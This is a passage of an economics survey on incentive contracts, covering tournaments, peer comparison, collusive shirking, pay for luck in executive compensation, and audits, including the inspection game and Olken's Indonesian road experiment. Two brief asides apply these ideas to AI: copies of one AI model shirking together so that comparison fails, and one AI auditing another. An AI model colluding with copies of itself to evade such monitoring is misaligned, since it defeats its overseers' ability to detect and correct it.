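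In their model the agent acts once and the principal then gets n independent readings, such as n student reviews of a teacher. With endless readings she would know his action and could reach the first-best, so what matters is how quickly she gets close. The answer depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how different two distributions are. If a reading x has probability p(x) when the agent shirks and q(x) when he works, the divergence is

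KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

This is the average log-likelihood ratio for shirking, per reading, when he does shirk. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. Swapping p and q generally changes it.

Frick and colleagues prove that the principal's extra cost from hidden effort shrinks roughly like e^(−nK), where K is the divergence for the hardest-to-detect deviation that would save the agent effort. They also prove that a contract with two wages, one for passing a test and one for failing it, achieves the same exponential rate as the best possible contract. If pay is instead a linear function of the data, the extra cost shrinks only like 1/n.

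To get the best rate, the cutoff for passing must be as lenient as incentives allow, just above a shirker's average score. With a lower cutoff, shirkers would usually pass once there was enough data. Leniency helps because it reduces false alarms, which really happen, and the agent needs compensation for that risk. Nobody shirks under a contract that works, so missed detections are hypothetical, and a high chance of them only requires a wider gap between the two wages.

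The effect is large in their example with normally distributed noise. Each reading is 1 plus noise if the agent works and 0 plus noise if he shirks. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the divergence is 1/2. A wage of w gives him satisfaction 1 − e^(−w/10), working reduces his satisfaction by 0.8, and the first-best wage is 16.1. The table shows how much more than 16.1 the principal pays on average.

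| Readings | Pass if average exceeds 0.1 | Pass if average exceeds 0.5 | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

With ten readings, the stricter test looks much better at classifying people. It fails 1 worker in 18 and would pass 1 shirker in 18. The lenient test would pass 38% of shirkers, but it fails only 1 worker in 450, and its extra cost is about a nineteenth of the stricter test's.

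These lenient tests differ from Mirrlees's contracts, which rely on a terrible penalty that even shirkers seldom suffer. Here the penalty is moderate, and with enough data a shirker would almost certainly get it. The fast convergence requires the agent's possible actions to be clearly distinct. It disappears if he can reduce his effort by tiny amounts, or change it as often as new data arrive. If the principal can't lower pay enough to keep the agent from earning more than he needs to take the job, missed detections also cost her money, because they make shirking more attractive and so raise what she must pay for work. With two possible actions, the best cutoff then makes missed detections and false alarms shrink at the same rate.

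A principal can also use the divergence to choose between monitoring systems. Suppose one system gives a bad reading for 80% of shirkers and 1% of workers, and another for 99% of shirkers and 20% of workers. The divergences are 3.2 and 1.5, so with enough data every principal in the main model should prefer the first system, whatever her agent's tastes. Someone who only needed to find out whether the agent had worked, not to motivate him, would eventually find the two systems equally good.

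## Comparing agents who face the same conditions

A landlord with no weather report can compare her tenant's harvest with the one on the farm next door. If both were poor, the weather was probably bad, but if only her tenant's was poor, she has more reason to suspect the tenant. Economists call this *relative performance evaluation*, which means judging an agent against others who faced the same conditions.

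Holmström defends using a neighbor's harvest to set a farmer's pay because, like a disaster report, it is evidence about luck. The practice seems to violate the *controllability principle* in accounting, that an agent's pay should depend only on things he controls, since the farmer doesn't control his neighbor's harvest.

### How much of a peer's luck to subtract

Suppose each agent's result is the sum of his effort, a common shock that affects everyone equally, and a private shock. The common shock has a variance of 4 and each private shock a variance of 1, so the variance of a single result due to luck is 5.

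The principal looks at how far a peer's result was from what she expected and subtracts a fraction b of that difference from the agent's result. Only 1 − b of the common shock is then left in the agent's score, but b times the peer's private shock has been added. The remaining variance is

4(1 − b)² + 1 + b²

This is smallest at b = 0.8, where it equals 1.8. Subtracting the whole difference would leave 2, because the agent's score would then include all of his peer's private luck.

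With n peers, the best weight on their average is 4n/(4n + 1), and the remaining variance is 1 + 4/(4n + 1).

| Peers | Best weight on their average | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The first peer provides most of the gain. The variance never falls below 1, because peers' outcomes carry no information about an agent's private luck.

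Information about a peer can greatly change how a principal should interpret an agent's result. Suppose that working contributes 10 to the result and shirking contributes 8, that luck follows a bell curve, and that 5% of agents shirk. An agent scores 7, and the principal knows that the agent's peer worked.

| What the principal sees | Likelihood ratio for shirking | Probability that he shirked |
|---|---|---|
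| Only the agent's 7 | 2.2 | 10% |
| The peer also scored 7 | 0.64 | 3% |
| The peer scored 12 | 55 | 74% |

### When comparison only adds noise

If there is no common shock, the remaining variance is 1 + b², so the best weight is zero. The peer's result then depends only on his own effort and luck.

Ranking agents in that situation can be expensive. Suppose two agents with independent luck work on separate projects like the one in the 169/64 example, where working lowers an agent's satisfaction by 2 units and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The principal gives a larger prize to the agent with the better result and a smaller one to the other, and tosses a coin if they tie. An agent wins the larger prize 50% of the time if both work and 30% of the time if only he shirks. Because working raises his chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the prizes have to differ by 10 units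 of satisfaction to make working worthwhile. The cheapest prizes are 17 and 7 units, or wages of 289 and 49. The average wage is 169, compared with 148 when the principal judges each agent separately.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, prove that when there is no common shock, ranking always costs more than a contract based on each agent's own result, unless the prizes are all equal. As in the proof about customer complaints, they replace a gamble with a sure payment, so that each result gives the agent the average satisfaction it would have earned him under ranking. Here a success wins 60% of the time, for an average of 13 units, and a failure wins 10% of the time, for an average of 8. The 169/64 contract gives the agent the same satisfactions but costs less, because he no longer bears the risk of his rival's luck. Green and Stokey note that their result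 is almost a special case of a theorem that Holmström published in 1982.

A peer's result can also have a negative weight. An ice-cream seller and an umbrella seller have opposite luck, so a good month for umbrellas is a reason to excuse poor ice-cream sales. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) review this literature and show that when luck is negatively correlated, the principal should reward the two agents for succeeding together. She should do the same when one agent's effort makes the other's more productive, even if their luck is unrelated.

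### Prizes for rank

In a *rank-order tournament*, the principal fixes the prizes in advance and awards them by order of finish, regardless of the margin of victory. A yardstick like the one above uses the size of the difference between results, and the principal can choose how much weight to give it.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analyze a contest between two equally able workers. Each raises his effort until the cost of a little more equals the prize gap multiplied by the resulting increase in his chance of winning. The level of the prizes affects only whether he enters. If private shocks have a variance of 1, a little more effort raises his chance of winning at a rate of about 28 percentage points per unit, so a prize gap of about 3.5 gives him the same incentive as a piece rate of 1. The common shock doesn't affect this incentive because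 it never changes who is ahead.

In equilibrium both workers make the same effort, so each wins half the time and the result is "purely random". Winning is therefore no evidence of having worked harder. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills have not tripled. The salary is a prize that motivates everyone competing for the job.

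They also find that workers who don't mind risk will put in the same efficient effort under a well-designed tournament, piece rate or fixed standard. For such workers, the main reason to use a tournament is that ranking them can be cheaper than measuring each person's output.

Green and Stokey show that when workers dislike risk and the common shock varies enough, the best contract that judges each worker separately pays a flat wage and induces no effort. By contrast, a tournament works equally well however much the shock varies. With enough contestants, the principal does as well as if she could see the shock, because a worker's rank in a large group very accurately measures his result with the shock removed. She doesn't need to know how large the shock tends to be.

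Tournaments also help with the principal's commitment problem. Fleckinger and colleagues point out that a principal who judges performance subjectively may be tempted to understate it to avoid paying a bonus. If she must award a fixed set of prizes, understating performance saves her no money.

### Sabotage and weak peers

With a weight of 0.8 on one peer, an agent gains as much from lowering the peer's result by 1 as from raising his own by 0.8. In a two-person tournament, lowering the peer's result helps him as much as raising his own by the same amount. Even without sabotage, an agent who spends an afternoon helping a colleague lowers his own score both by neglecting his own work and by raising the standard he is judged against. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together harms cooperation or leads to collusion.

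An agent who can influence the choice of peers has an easier way to raise his adjusted score. If he is compared with someone whose result is usually 2 lower than the principal believes, his score rises by 1.6 with no extra effort. Company boards face this problem when they choose which firms to compare their executives with. Lazear and Rosen show that handicaps can allow workers of unequal ability to compete efficiently, but the organizer has to know their abilities in advance.

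### Shirking together

Suppose both agents shirk in the tournament with wages of 289 and 49. Each still wins half the time and avoids the 2 units of disutility from effort. If only one of them worked, his chance of winning would rise to 70%, but that increase is worth exactly 2 units, so he would be no better off. Both shirking is therefore an equilibrium, as is both working, and the agents prefer the one in which both shirk.

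*Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) describes this as a typical flaw in contracts that are otherwise the best available for several agents. One remedy is to make work worthwhile whatever the others do, and here a slightly larger prize gap is enough. But if the agents can make a binding agreement to shirk and split the prizes, each gets a sure 169, which is worth 13 units to him, compared with 10 units from working honestly.

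Glover also considers auditing each agent. The informativeness principle implies that an agent's pay should not depend on his colleague's audit when that audit carries no information about his own effort. But if the principal wants to rule out joint shirking, she should pay an agent most when his own audit suggests that he worked and his colleague's suggests shirking, so that each agent profits from working if the other shirks.

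If agents can see each other's effort and expect to keep working together, the principal may do better to pay for joint performance than to compare them, because joint pay gives each agent a reason to keep the others working.

Agents don't need an agreement to defeat a comparison. If everyone shirks for his own reasons, a principal who assumes that the peers worked will mistake the shared shirking for bad luck and subtract it. In the common-shock example, shirking lowers a result by 2. If the agent and his one peer both shirk, his adjusted score falls by only 0.4. With ten peers who all shirk, it falls by about 0.05. Adding peers makes it easier to catch one shirker among workers and harder to notice that everyone is shirking. (Copies of one AI model may be peers of this kind.)

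In the earlier table, when the peer also scored 7, the likelihood ratio was 0.64, which seemed to clear the agent. If the peer had been shirking and the principal had known it, the same two scores would have given a ratio of 3.8.

She could look at the group's average instead, which falls by 2. But the common shock has a standard deviation of 2 and doesn't average out, so even with a thousand agents the drop would look like ordinary bad luck. To do better, she needs evidence from outside the group, such as a weather report.

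Rasmusen presents a model by Joseph Farrell in which comparing managers greatly reduces the pay needed to motivate them, but can fail if they coordinate. A manager can investigate two production techniques, each of which has a 10% chance of being cheap, or pick one at random. To make him investigate, the shareholders of a monopoly would have to pay him 22,026 for low costs and 0.33 for high costs, or 4,185 on average. If a rival firm is in the same situation, they can instead pay a flat 2.72 and threaten a severe penalty if only the rival finds a cheap technique. Rasmusen calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each manager investigates out of fear of the other. But if each technique costs the same at both firms, both managers can always pick the first one without investigating. Their costs will then always match, so neither will have any reason to start investigating.

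Glover describes a similar danger in banking. If a government is more likely to rescue banks when several are failing at once, each bank has a reason to take the same bad risks as the others. One proposed remedy is to let surviving banks buy failed banks' assets cheaply, which would give each bank a reason to take different risks from the others.

### Chicken growers

Growers raise chickens for a processing company that supplies the chicks and feed, and they often earn more if they do better than other growers. In *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, Knoeber and Thurman (1994) studied growers whose company switched their pay from a tournament to a yardstick. According to Kirstein's summary in *Turniertheorie* (2009), the data cover 75 growers and 1,174 flocks between November 1981 and December 1985.

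Until June 1984, the company ranked flocks slaughtered within the same ten days by their cost per pound, which was mostly feed. For most of that time, growers in the worst quarter earned 2.6 cents a pound, and each better quarter earned 0.3 cents more than the one below it. After June 1984, a grower with average costs earned 3.2 cents a pound. Lower costs raised his pay and higher costs reduced it, in proportion to the difference from the average, with a minimum of 2.6 cents.

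The company also changed the general level of pay once under each system, without changing the rewards for doing better. As the theory predicts, performance didn't change either time, although it did change when the yardstick replaced the tournament. This supports the theory only modestly, because these pay changes were small, about 6%.

Less able growers' costs varied more under the tournament, which fits the prediction that the weaker contestant will gamble. But the difference persisted under the yardstick, where the theory predicts no difference. Kirstein suggests that the minimum rate still protected weak growers who gambled. Another explanation is that these growers were less consistent and did not choose the variation.

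The company gave more skilled growers larger flocks, which are harder to manage, and used the timing of deliveries to influence which growers competed against each other. Kirstein treats both as ways to keep contests even, and the company did less of both under the yardstick.

A grower's rank in a tournament depends on his private luck and ability as well as his effort, so an agricultural economist overstated the case in telling Grist that "a tournament allows me to observe an unobservable action." *The Tournament System*, an industry web page from Chicken Check In, cites a later estimate by Knoeber and Thurman that companies remove about 97% of the economic risk that an independent grower would face. That figure includes risk the company removes by owning the birds and paying for the feed, so it doesn't measure how well comparing growers filters out luck.

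### Fruit pickers

In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) studied a British fruit farm where basing pay on comparisons between workers worked badly. The farm paid pickers for each kilogram, but the rate fell as the average productivity in their field rose, so anyone who picked faster reduced everyone else's pay. Halfway through the season, the farm switched to an ordinary piece rate, and the average picker went from about 5 kilograms an hour to about 8. After controlling for other differences, the researchers estimated a gain of at least 50%.

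A difference in output before and after the change in pay could be due to riper fruit or more practice. But under relative pay, pickers had held back more when they worked beside friends, and the change in pay made no difference for a crop that grew on tall, dense bushes, where they couldn't see one another. Practice alone would not produce this pattern. The pattern also suggests that the pickers were not holding back simply out of kindness, since they could be kind to each other without being seen.

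Comparing the pickers with each other would not have exposed the slow work, because they were all slow. When the farm changed what it paid them for, it found out how much faster they could work. The chicken growers, by contrast, worked on separate farms, which probably made it much harder for them to hold back together.

Most studies don't compare tournaments with another incentive scheme. For example, Fleckinger and colleagues cite research by Victor Lavy in Israel, which found that tournaments improved teachers' effort and performance compared with no incentive.

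Even without relative pay, a peer's output may not be an independent measure of shared conditions. *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) studied workers whose pay didn't depend on anyone else's output. Workers were about 10% more productive beside friends who were more able than they were, and about 10% less productive beside friends who were less able. A principal who judged one friend's output against another's would therefore be partly measuring the effect of their friendship.

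## Why principals reward and punish luck they could filter out

Under the informativeness principle, an oil executive's pay and job security should not depend on the price of oil, which his directors can look up for free, unless a change in the price is evidence about what he did.

Economists have tested this prediction mainly on the chief executives of American companies, whose pay is public. In most of these tests, pay does respond to luck.

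### Splitting a result into luck and the rest

Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001) became the model for this research. It uses a two-stage method to study three kinds of luck: oil prices for oil companies, exchange rates for companies that compete with imports, and industry-wide shocks for companies in general.

First, the researcher estimates how a company's performance moves with the luck factor. Suppose an oil company's stock return has tended to rise by 0.6 percentage points for every 1% rise in the oil price. In a year when the oil price rises by 20%, the predicted return is 12%. If the actual return is 15%, the oil price doesn't explain the other 3 percentage points.

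Second, the researcher estimates how the executive's pay responds to each part. If the board filters out the oil price, pay should respond to the 3 points but not the 12.

Papers in this field usually call the predicted part "luck" and the remainder "skill". But the remainder would also include the effects of a refinery fire, so the method can show that a board rewards observable luck without showing that the rest of the pay rewards skill.

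Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, applied the method to American companies between 1992 and 2014, using industry and market returns as the luck factors. At a company of median risk, each percentage point of return from good luck raised the chief executive's annual pay by about $13,000. At a company of median size, that is about $1 for every $1,000 that luck added to its market value. Their estimates imply about $16,600 for a percentage point of return from skill, so boards rewarded good luck at nearly four-fifths the rate for skill.

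A one-standard-deviation change in luck therefore moved pay by about $350,000, or 8% of the average. Luck still accounts for little of the variation in pay, since all the variables in the regression together explain less than 3% of it. Some of the link between luck and pay may also be mechanical, because annual pay here includes new grants of stock and options. If a board grants the same number of shares every year, the grant is worth more after the share price rises, whatever the cause.

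Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy's older test, from 1990, gives a different result. It relates pay growth to both the company's return and its industry's return. When Daniel and colleagues reran it, they found that for a given company return, pay grew more slowly when the industry's return was higher, as the theory of peer comparison predicts.

### Captured boards and the question of asymmetry

One explanation for pay for luck is that executives have captured their boards and in effect set their own pay. In support of this, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that luck affected pay more at companies without an outside shareholder who owned at least 5%.

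But a powerful executive profits from having his pay depend on luck only if the board shields him from part of the loss. Suppose luck raises or lowers his annual pay by $100,000 with equal probability. His average pay is unchanged, so if he dislikes risk he would rather not have the gamble. If the board limits his loss to $50,000, he gains $25,000 a year on average. An early version of Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn's *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (2003) makes the related point that an executive whose pay moves with the stock market can expect only the return that the market gives anyone for bearing that risk.

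Capture would therefore show up as pay that rises more with good luck than it falls with bad. Garvey and Milbourn reported in 2006 that executives gained 79 cents for every $1,000 of good luck and lost 60 cents for every $1,000 of bad luck. According to WashU's *Corporate governance has dark side and bright side*, some companies granted more stock options in down markets and didn't cut them in up markets. A study summarized by CFA Institute (2015) found that boards rewarded executives for luck or for beating their industry, whichever led to more pay.

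Daniel and colleagues dispute that executive pay responds less to bad luck than to good luck. The two-stage method requires at least 17 choices, such as how to define an industry, and the reasonable options combine into nearly 3.5 million versions of the test. They ran 205 versions, and fewer than 2% showed a significantly smaller response to bad luck at the 10% level. If good and bad luck had equal effects, chance would produce that result in about 5% of independent tests. In their main version, pay responded slightly more to bad luck than to good luck, though the difference was not significant.

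They reproduced the asymmetry using Garvey and Milbourn's method, but it was close to zero after 2001. They also attribute it to the largest companies, because it loses statistical significance when they drop the top 1% of companies each year. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the estimated gap between good and bad luck doubled, from 4 cents per $1,000 to 8, and lost significance because the estimate became less precise. The gap reversed only when they dropped the top 5%. The absence of asymmetry in later years is better evidence that it isn't a general feature of executive pay.

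Their results also bear on whether weak governance increases pay for luck. For each of six measures, the table shows how much a percentage point of good luck added to annual pay in companies above and below the median.

| Sign of weak governance | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Many restrictions on shareholders' rights | $15,500 | $12,600 |
| Low ownership by institutions | $12,100 | $14,300 |
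| Few independent directors | $19,200 | $10,500 |
| Many "co-opted" directors | $8,300 | $21,400 |
| Chief executive owns a lot of stock | $12,400 | $13,400 |
| Chief executive has served for a long time | $8,700 | $15,300 |

Pay for luck is higher under weak governance on two measures and lower on four. Daniel and colleagues designed these comparisons to look for asymmetry, which they didn't find in any group, and the individual estimates are imprecise. Still, if this is the pattern across companies, it is hard to see capture as the main cause of pay for luck.

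### Losing a job in a bad year for the industry

Captured directors might overpay a chief executive, but they would have little reason to fire him because his whole industry had a bad year. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that boards do fire chief executives for industry downturns. They collected 3,365 chief executive departures at American companies between 1993 and 2009 and classified 875 of them as forced. When industry performance fell from its 90th to its 10th percentile, the probability of a forced departure doubled. A fall in the whole market had a smaller effect. Earlier studies of data from the 1970s and 1980s had found that boards filtered out such shocks.

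The downturn made little difference to executives who were outperforming their peers and a large difference to those who were underperforming. This could be a sensible response if performance relative to peers reveals more about an executive's suitability in a downturn. Suppose one chief executive in five is unsuitable. In good years, 50% of unsuitable executives and 40% of suitable ones fall behind their peers, while in bad years the figures are 60% and 30%. An executive who falls behind is then 24% likely to be unsuitable in a good year and 33% likely in a bad one. A board that replaces anyone more than 30% likely to be unsuitable will fire underperformers only in bad years, even though it judges executives only against their peers.

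A board that forgot to allow for the downturn would produce a similar pattern, because laggards are already closest to dismissal. Stock market reactions might help distinguish the two explanations, since investors should dislike mistaken firings. But Jenter and Kanaan (2014), in *Internet Appendix for "CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation"*, found no evidence that share prices reacted differently to departures in industry recessions and in booms.

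There is some evidence for the harder-test explanation in *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover*, which examines large cuts in import tariffs. Forced departures became more likely after the cuts, especially at companies with low productivity, and performance then improved relative to similar companies that had kept their chief executives. The tariff cut was bad luck, but it may have exposed managers who could not cope with more competition. (Companies that have just done very badly also tend to recover somewhat anyway, and matching may not remove all of that effect.)

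Boards may also make mistakes when shareholders heavily influence the decision to fire a CEO, as *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman et al., 2014) suggests. If so, a board that is less independent of its shareholders could punish more bad luck, the reverse of the capture story.

All of this assumes that the effect exists, but Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) argue in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* that it mostly doesn't. Companies rarely announce that they have fired a CEO, so researchers rely on press reports and on age, typically treating a departure before 60 as forced unless there is evidence otherwise. Journalists may be more likely to call a departure a firing when the company is doing badly, which would link downturns to "forced" departures even if boards ignored the downturns.

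The results also depend on how researchers measure returns. A few extreme years can dominate an analysis of raw returns, but they have less influence with logarithms or percentile ranks. Fee and colleagues found that a company's own poor performance predicted departures whichever measure they used, while a separate industry effect appeared only in some versions of the analysis. They conclude that boards filter out industry returns reasonably well when deciding on dismissals. Dismissal for bad luck is therefore much less firmly established than pay for luck.

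### Luck that is easier to see

An industry downturn might reveal something about an executive, but it is harder to argue that a shot bouncing in off the goalpost rather than out reveals anything about the player.

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared football shots that hit the goalpost. Of these, 10,679 bounced away and 2,387 went in, according to an article in The Conversation. Gauriot and Page matched each scoring shot with failed shots from within 45 centimeters of the same place on the pitch. The scorers had not played better in general, but journalists gave them higher ratings and coaches gave them more time on the pitch in the next match. The scorers' later performance didn't justify the extra time.

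A lucky goal helped up-and-coming players more than established ones, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019). We would expect this if coaches mistook the goal for evidence of ability, because new evidence should change their opinion most about players they know least. But the goal also helped more when it was critical to the match result. A deflection off the post is no better evidence of skill at 0–0 than at 4–0, so coaches and commentators seem to have been responding to how much the goal mattered.

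Psychologists call this kind of error *outcome bias*, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found it in five studies in which undergraduates rated medical decisions and monetary gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision to operate as better when he survived.

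The first of those studies had only 20 participants, and each saw the same decision with both outcomes. Some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the study with 692 people, each of whom saw one outcome. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the 8% risk and the result before rating the decision. The average rating was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than a randomly chosen person who read about a failure between 71% and 78% of the time. Even participants who said that the outcome should not count rated the decision higher when it succeeded.

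People make a similar mistake about themselves. In experiments described by Chicago Booth, participants who guessed coin tosses used their results to predict how well they would guess in future, and failures affected their expectations more than successes did. In *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) also find that people attribute success and failure too much to skill or effort.

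None of these people had a captured board or an executive to retain, so outcome bias can arise without either. Outcome bias is therefore a plausible cause of pay for luck, but this doesn't show how much of executive pay it explains. It may affect directors less, because they have advisers and make the same decision every year with industry figures in front of them.

### Reasons to pay for luck deliberately

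A board may know that its chief executive was lucky and still pay him more. When an industry does well, other companies in it can afford to offer him more, so his company has to raise his pay to keep him. In a downturn, those offers stop and his pay can fall. Unlike capture, this explanation predicts that pay should respond about equally to good and bad luck, as Daniel and colleagues found.

Another reason is that executives can choose how much their companies depend on luck. Holmström warns that boards should generally not filter oil prices fully out of oil executives' pay, because that would distort investment and other important decisions.

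Suppose two oil companies are identical until the executive of one correctly expects higher prices and expands. His company's return now rises by 0.9 points for every 1% rise in the oil price, while the other's still rises by 0.6. When oil goes up by 20%, his shareholders gain 18% and the other company's gain 12%. The extra 6 points come from his decision, but a researcher who estimates each company's sensitivity from its own returns will count all 18 as luck. If the board also treated all 18 as luck when setting his pay, he would have no financial reason to forecast the oil price. If it rewards the decision, an executive who expanded on a hunch would earn the same amount. The board then still pays for some luck, but it does so to motivate a decision it can't easily judge.

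Private-equity investors usually watch their managers closely, yet the companies they own don't base pay on relative performance more than other companies do. Fee and colleagues, however, cite evidence that these investors do filter industry performance out of dismissals. If they can recognize luck when deciding whom to fire, they can presumably recognize it when setting pay, which suggests that they have a reason to leave luck in pay. The evidence on pay and dismissals comes from different studies, so it is only suggestive, but neither capture nor outcome bias explains the difference well.

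Retention and exposure to shocks are harder to tell apart, because both predict that pay rises and falls with the industry. If retention is the reason, luck should affect pay most for executives whom other companies want to hire, whereas if exposure is the reason, luck should affect pay most where the executive can expand, contract or hedge before the shock. Even a clear result on retention could have another explanation, since an executive whom everyone wants to hire may also have more power over his own board.

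## Audits and inspections

An audit is a signal that the principal pays for, and it usually measures the agent's action more directly than the outcome does. A landlord can visit to see whether her tenant has weeded the field, and a tax office can ask for receipts. Because each audit costs money, the principal has to decide how often to audit and what should prompt an audit.

Suppose that in the 169/64 example an audit shows for certain whether the agent worked. The principal can then pay a flat 144 and take it all back if she catches him shirking. If the agent works, he gets 12 units of satisfaction minus 2 for his effort, or 10. If he shirks, he gets 12 when she doesn't audit him and 0 when she does, so a 1 in 6 chance of an audit is enough to deter him.

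She can do this with fewer audits if she audits only after failures. Shirkers fail 60% of the time, so auditing 5 of every 18 failures gives a shirker the same 1-in-6 chance of an audit. Because everyone works and workers fail only 20% of the time, she audits just 1 agent in 18.

| When she audits | Share of those cases audited | Share of all agents audited | Cheaper than the 169/64 contract if an audit costs less than |
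|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 17% | 17% | 24 |
| After failures | 28% | 6% | 72 |
| After successes | 42% | 33% | 12 |

Auditing only failures takes a third as many audits as auditing at random because the likelihood ratio for failure is 3. In 1980, Stanley Baiman and Joel Demski analyzed audits that depend on the outcome. A bad outcome isn't always the best trigger for an audit, because an agent whose pay has already fallen has less left to lose. Under the 169/64 contract, an audit could take 13 units of utility from a shirker who succeeded but only 8 from one who failed.

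In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, the principal can't see the outcome without an audit, so she relies on the agent's report. Suppose a borrower owes 50. If he pays it, the lender doesn't audit him. If he says he earned less than 50, she audits him and takes whatever he has. A borrower who can pay owes 50 however much more he earned, so he gains nothing by lying about the rest, and she needs to audit only claims of bad luck. Under this contract those claims are all true, but she has to audit them anyway, because otherwise borrowers who could pay would make them too.

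When people apply for benefits, high claims are the suspicious ones. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that commits in advance to an audit rate for each possible claim. Suppose the agency pays benefits of 1, 2 or 3, and a false claimant who is caught repays the benefit and the same amount again. Someone entitled to 1 will tell the truth if the agency audits slightly more than a quarter of claims for 2 and slightly more than a third of claims for 3. It need not audit claims for 1. At exactly a quarter and a third, he would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the agency. In some cases there is therefore no best policy, because the agency could always save a little more by lowering its audit rates closer to the point of indifference.

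### Rare audits and large penalties

A violation that gains the agent 10 stops being worthwhile if he has a 10% chance of losing 100, or a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Audits are expensive, while raising fines costs almost nothing, so Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime seems to imply that audits should be very rare and fines enormous.

One obstacle, as with Mirrlees's penalties, is that agents have a limited amount to lose. If the agent in the first example had 120 units of satisfaction to lose instead of 12, the principal could audit 1 agent in 60 instead of 1 in 6.

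False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 1% of the honest agents they examine. If they audit 10% of agents and fine violators 100, 1 honest agent in 1,000 loses 100. If they audit 1% and fine violators 1,000, 1 honest agent in 10,000 loses 1,000. The average loss is the same, but agents who dislike risk prefer the smaller fine.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies this choice for lenders and others who score applicants. In its example, a rejected applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of his assets at a cost of 0.2. If he is caught faking, he loses acceptance, which is worth 1 to him, and incurs a penalty of 1, so his total loss is 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking has an expected cost of 0.3 and he fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0 and he earns the credential.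 He switches at 20%, where both options cost 0.6. Auditing beyond that point costs money and accuses more honest applicants without deterring him further, so welfare in the model is highest when auditing is just enough to deter faking. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties with more detection.

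### The inspection game

So far the principal has carried out the audits she announced. But if everyone complies, every audit costs her money and finds nothing, so she will want to skip the audits. The *inspection game* describes what happens if she can't commit to carrying them out.

Suppose a violation gains the agent 10, but he loses 100 if the principal audits him and catches it. An audit costs her 2, and catching a violation is worth 20 to her. If he never violated, she would never audit, and then he would violate. If he always violated, she would always audit, and then he would stop. So in equilibrium, both must be unpredictable. She audits 10% of the time, which makes him indifferent between violating and complying because his expected loss, 10% of 100, equals his gain. He violates 10% of the time, which makes her indifferent between auditing and not auditing because her expected benefit,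 10% of 20, equals the cost of an audit.

| | Audits | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty rises from 100 to 200 | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of an audit falls from 2 to 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Value of a catch rises from 20 to 40 | 10% | 5% |

Doubling the penalty halves the audits and leaves violations unchanged. Of 1,000 agents, 100 still violate, but the audits now catch 5 of them instead of 10. Someone who counted only the catches might think that violations had halved. (Training one AI system to solve problems while another audits it can create a similar game.)

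The paradox depends on the inspector noticing that she can audit less often when the penalty rises. If a fixed budget kept her auditing 10% of agents after the penalty doubled, violations would stop.

The principal can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate in advance. Suppose each violation does her 50 of harm. Without commitment, she loses an average of 5 per agent to violations, and her audits save her only as much as they cost. If she commits to auditing 11% of agents whatever she expects to find, nobody violates and she spends 0.22 per agent. Once she commits, doubling the penalty does help, because she can deter everyone with half as many audits. Das and colleagues prove that in their model, where the principal commits, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only benefit her. To commit in practice, she might publish her audit criteria or let someone else draw the names of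 the agents to audit.

### A certain audit of Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in which the principal committed to audits in advance. It covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road. Before construction began, 283 of them, chosen by lottery, learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. The agency confirmed this by letter and carried out some audits early to make the commitment credible.

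Olken measured theft separately from the audits. After the villages finished their roads, his engineers dug holes in each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages to estimate what the road had cost, and he compared that estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some sand blows off trucks, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears without theft.

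On average, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual level for roads alone, but is significant when related work such as culverts is included. Olken found no improvement in cheap aspects of the road, such as its grade and the shape of its stones. More skilled builders should have improved these, so this is evidence against the explanation that spending gaps shrank because builders became more skilled and wasted less material.

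The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterward.

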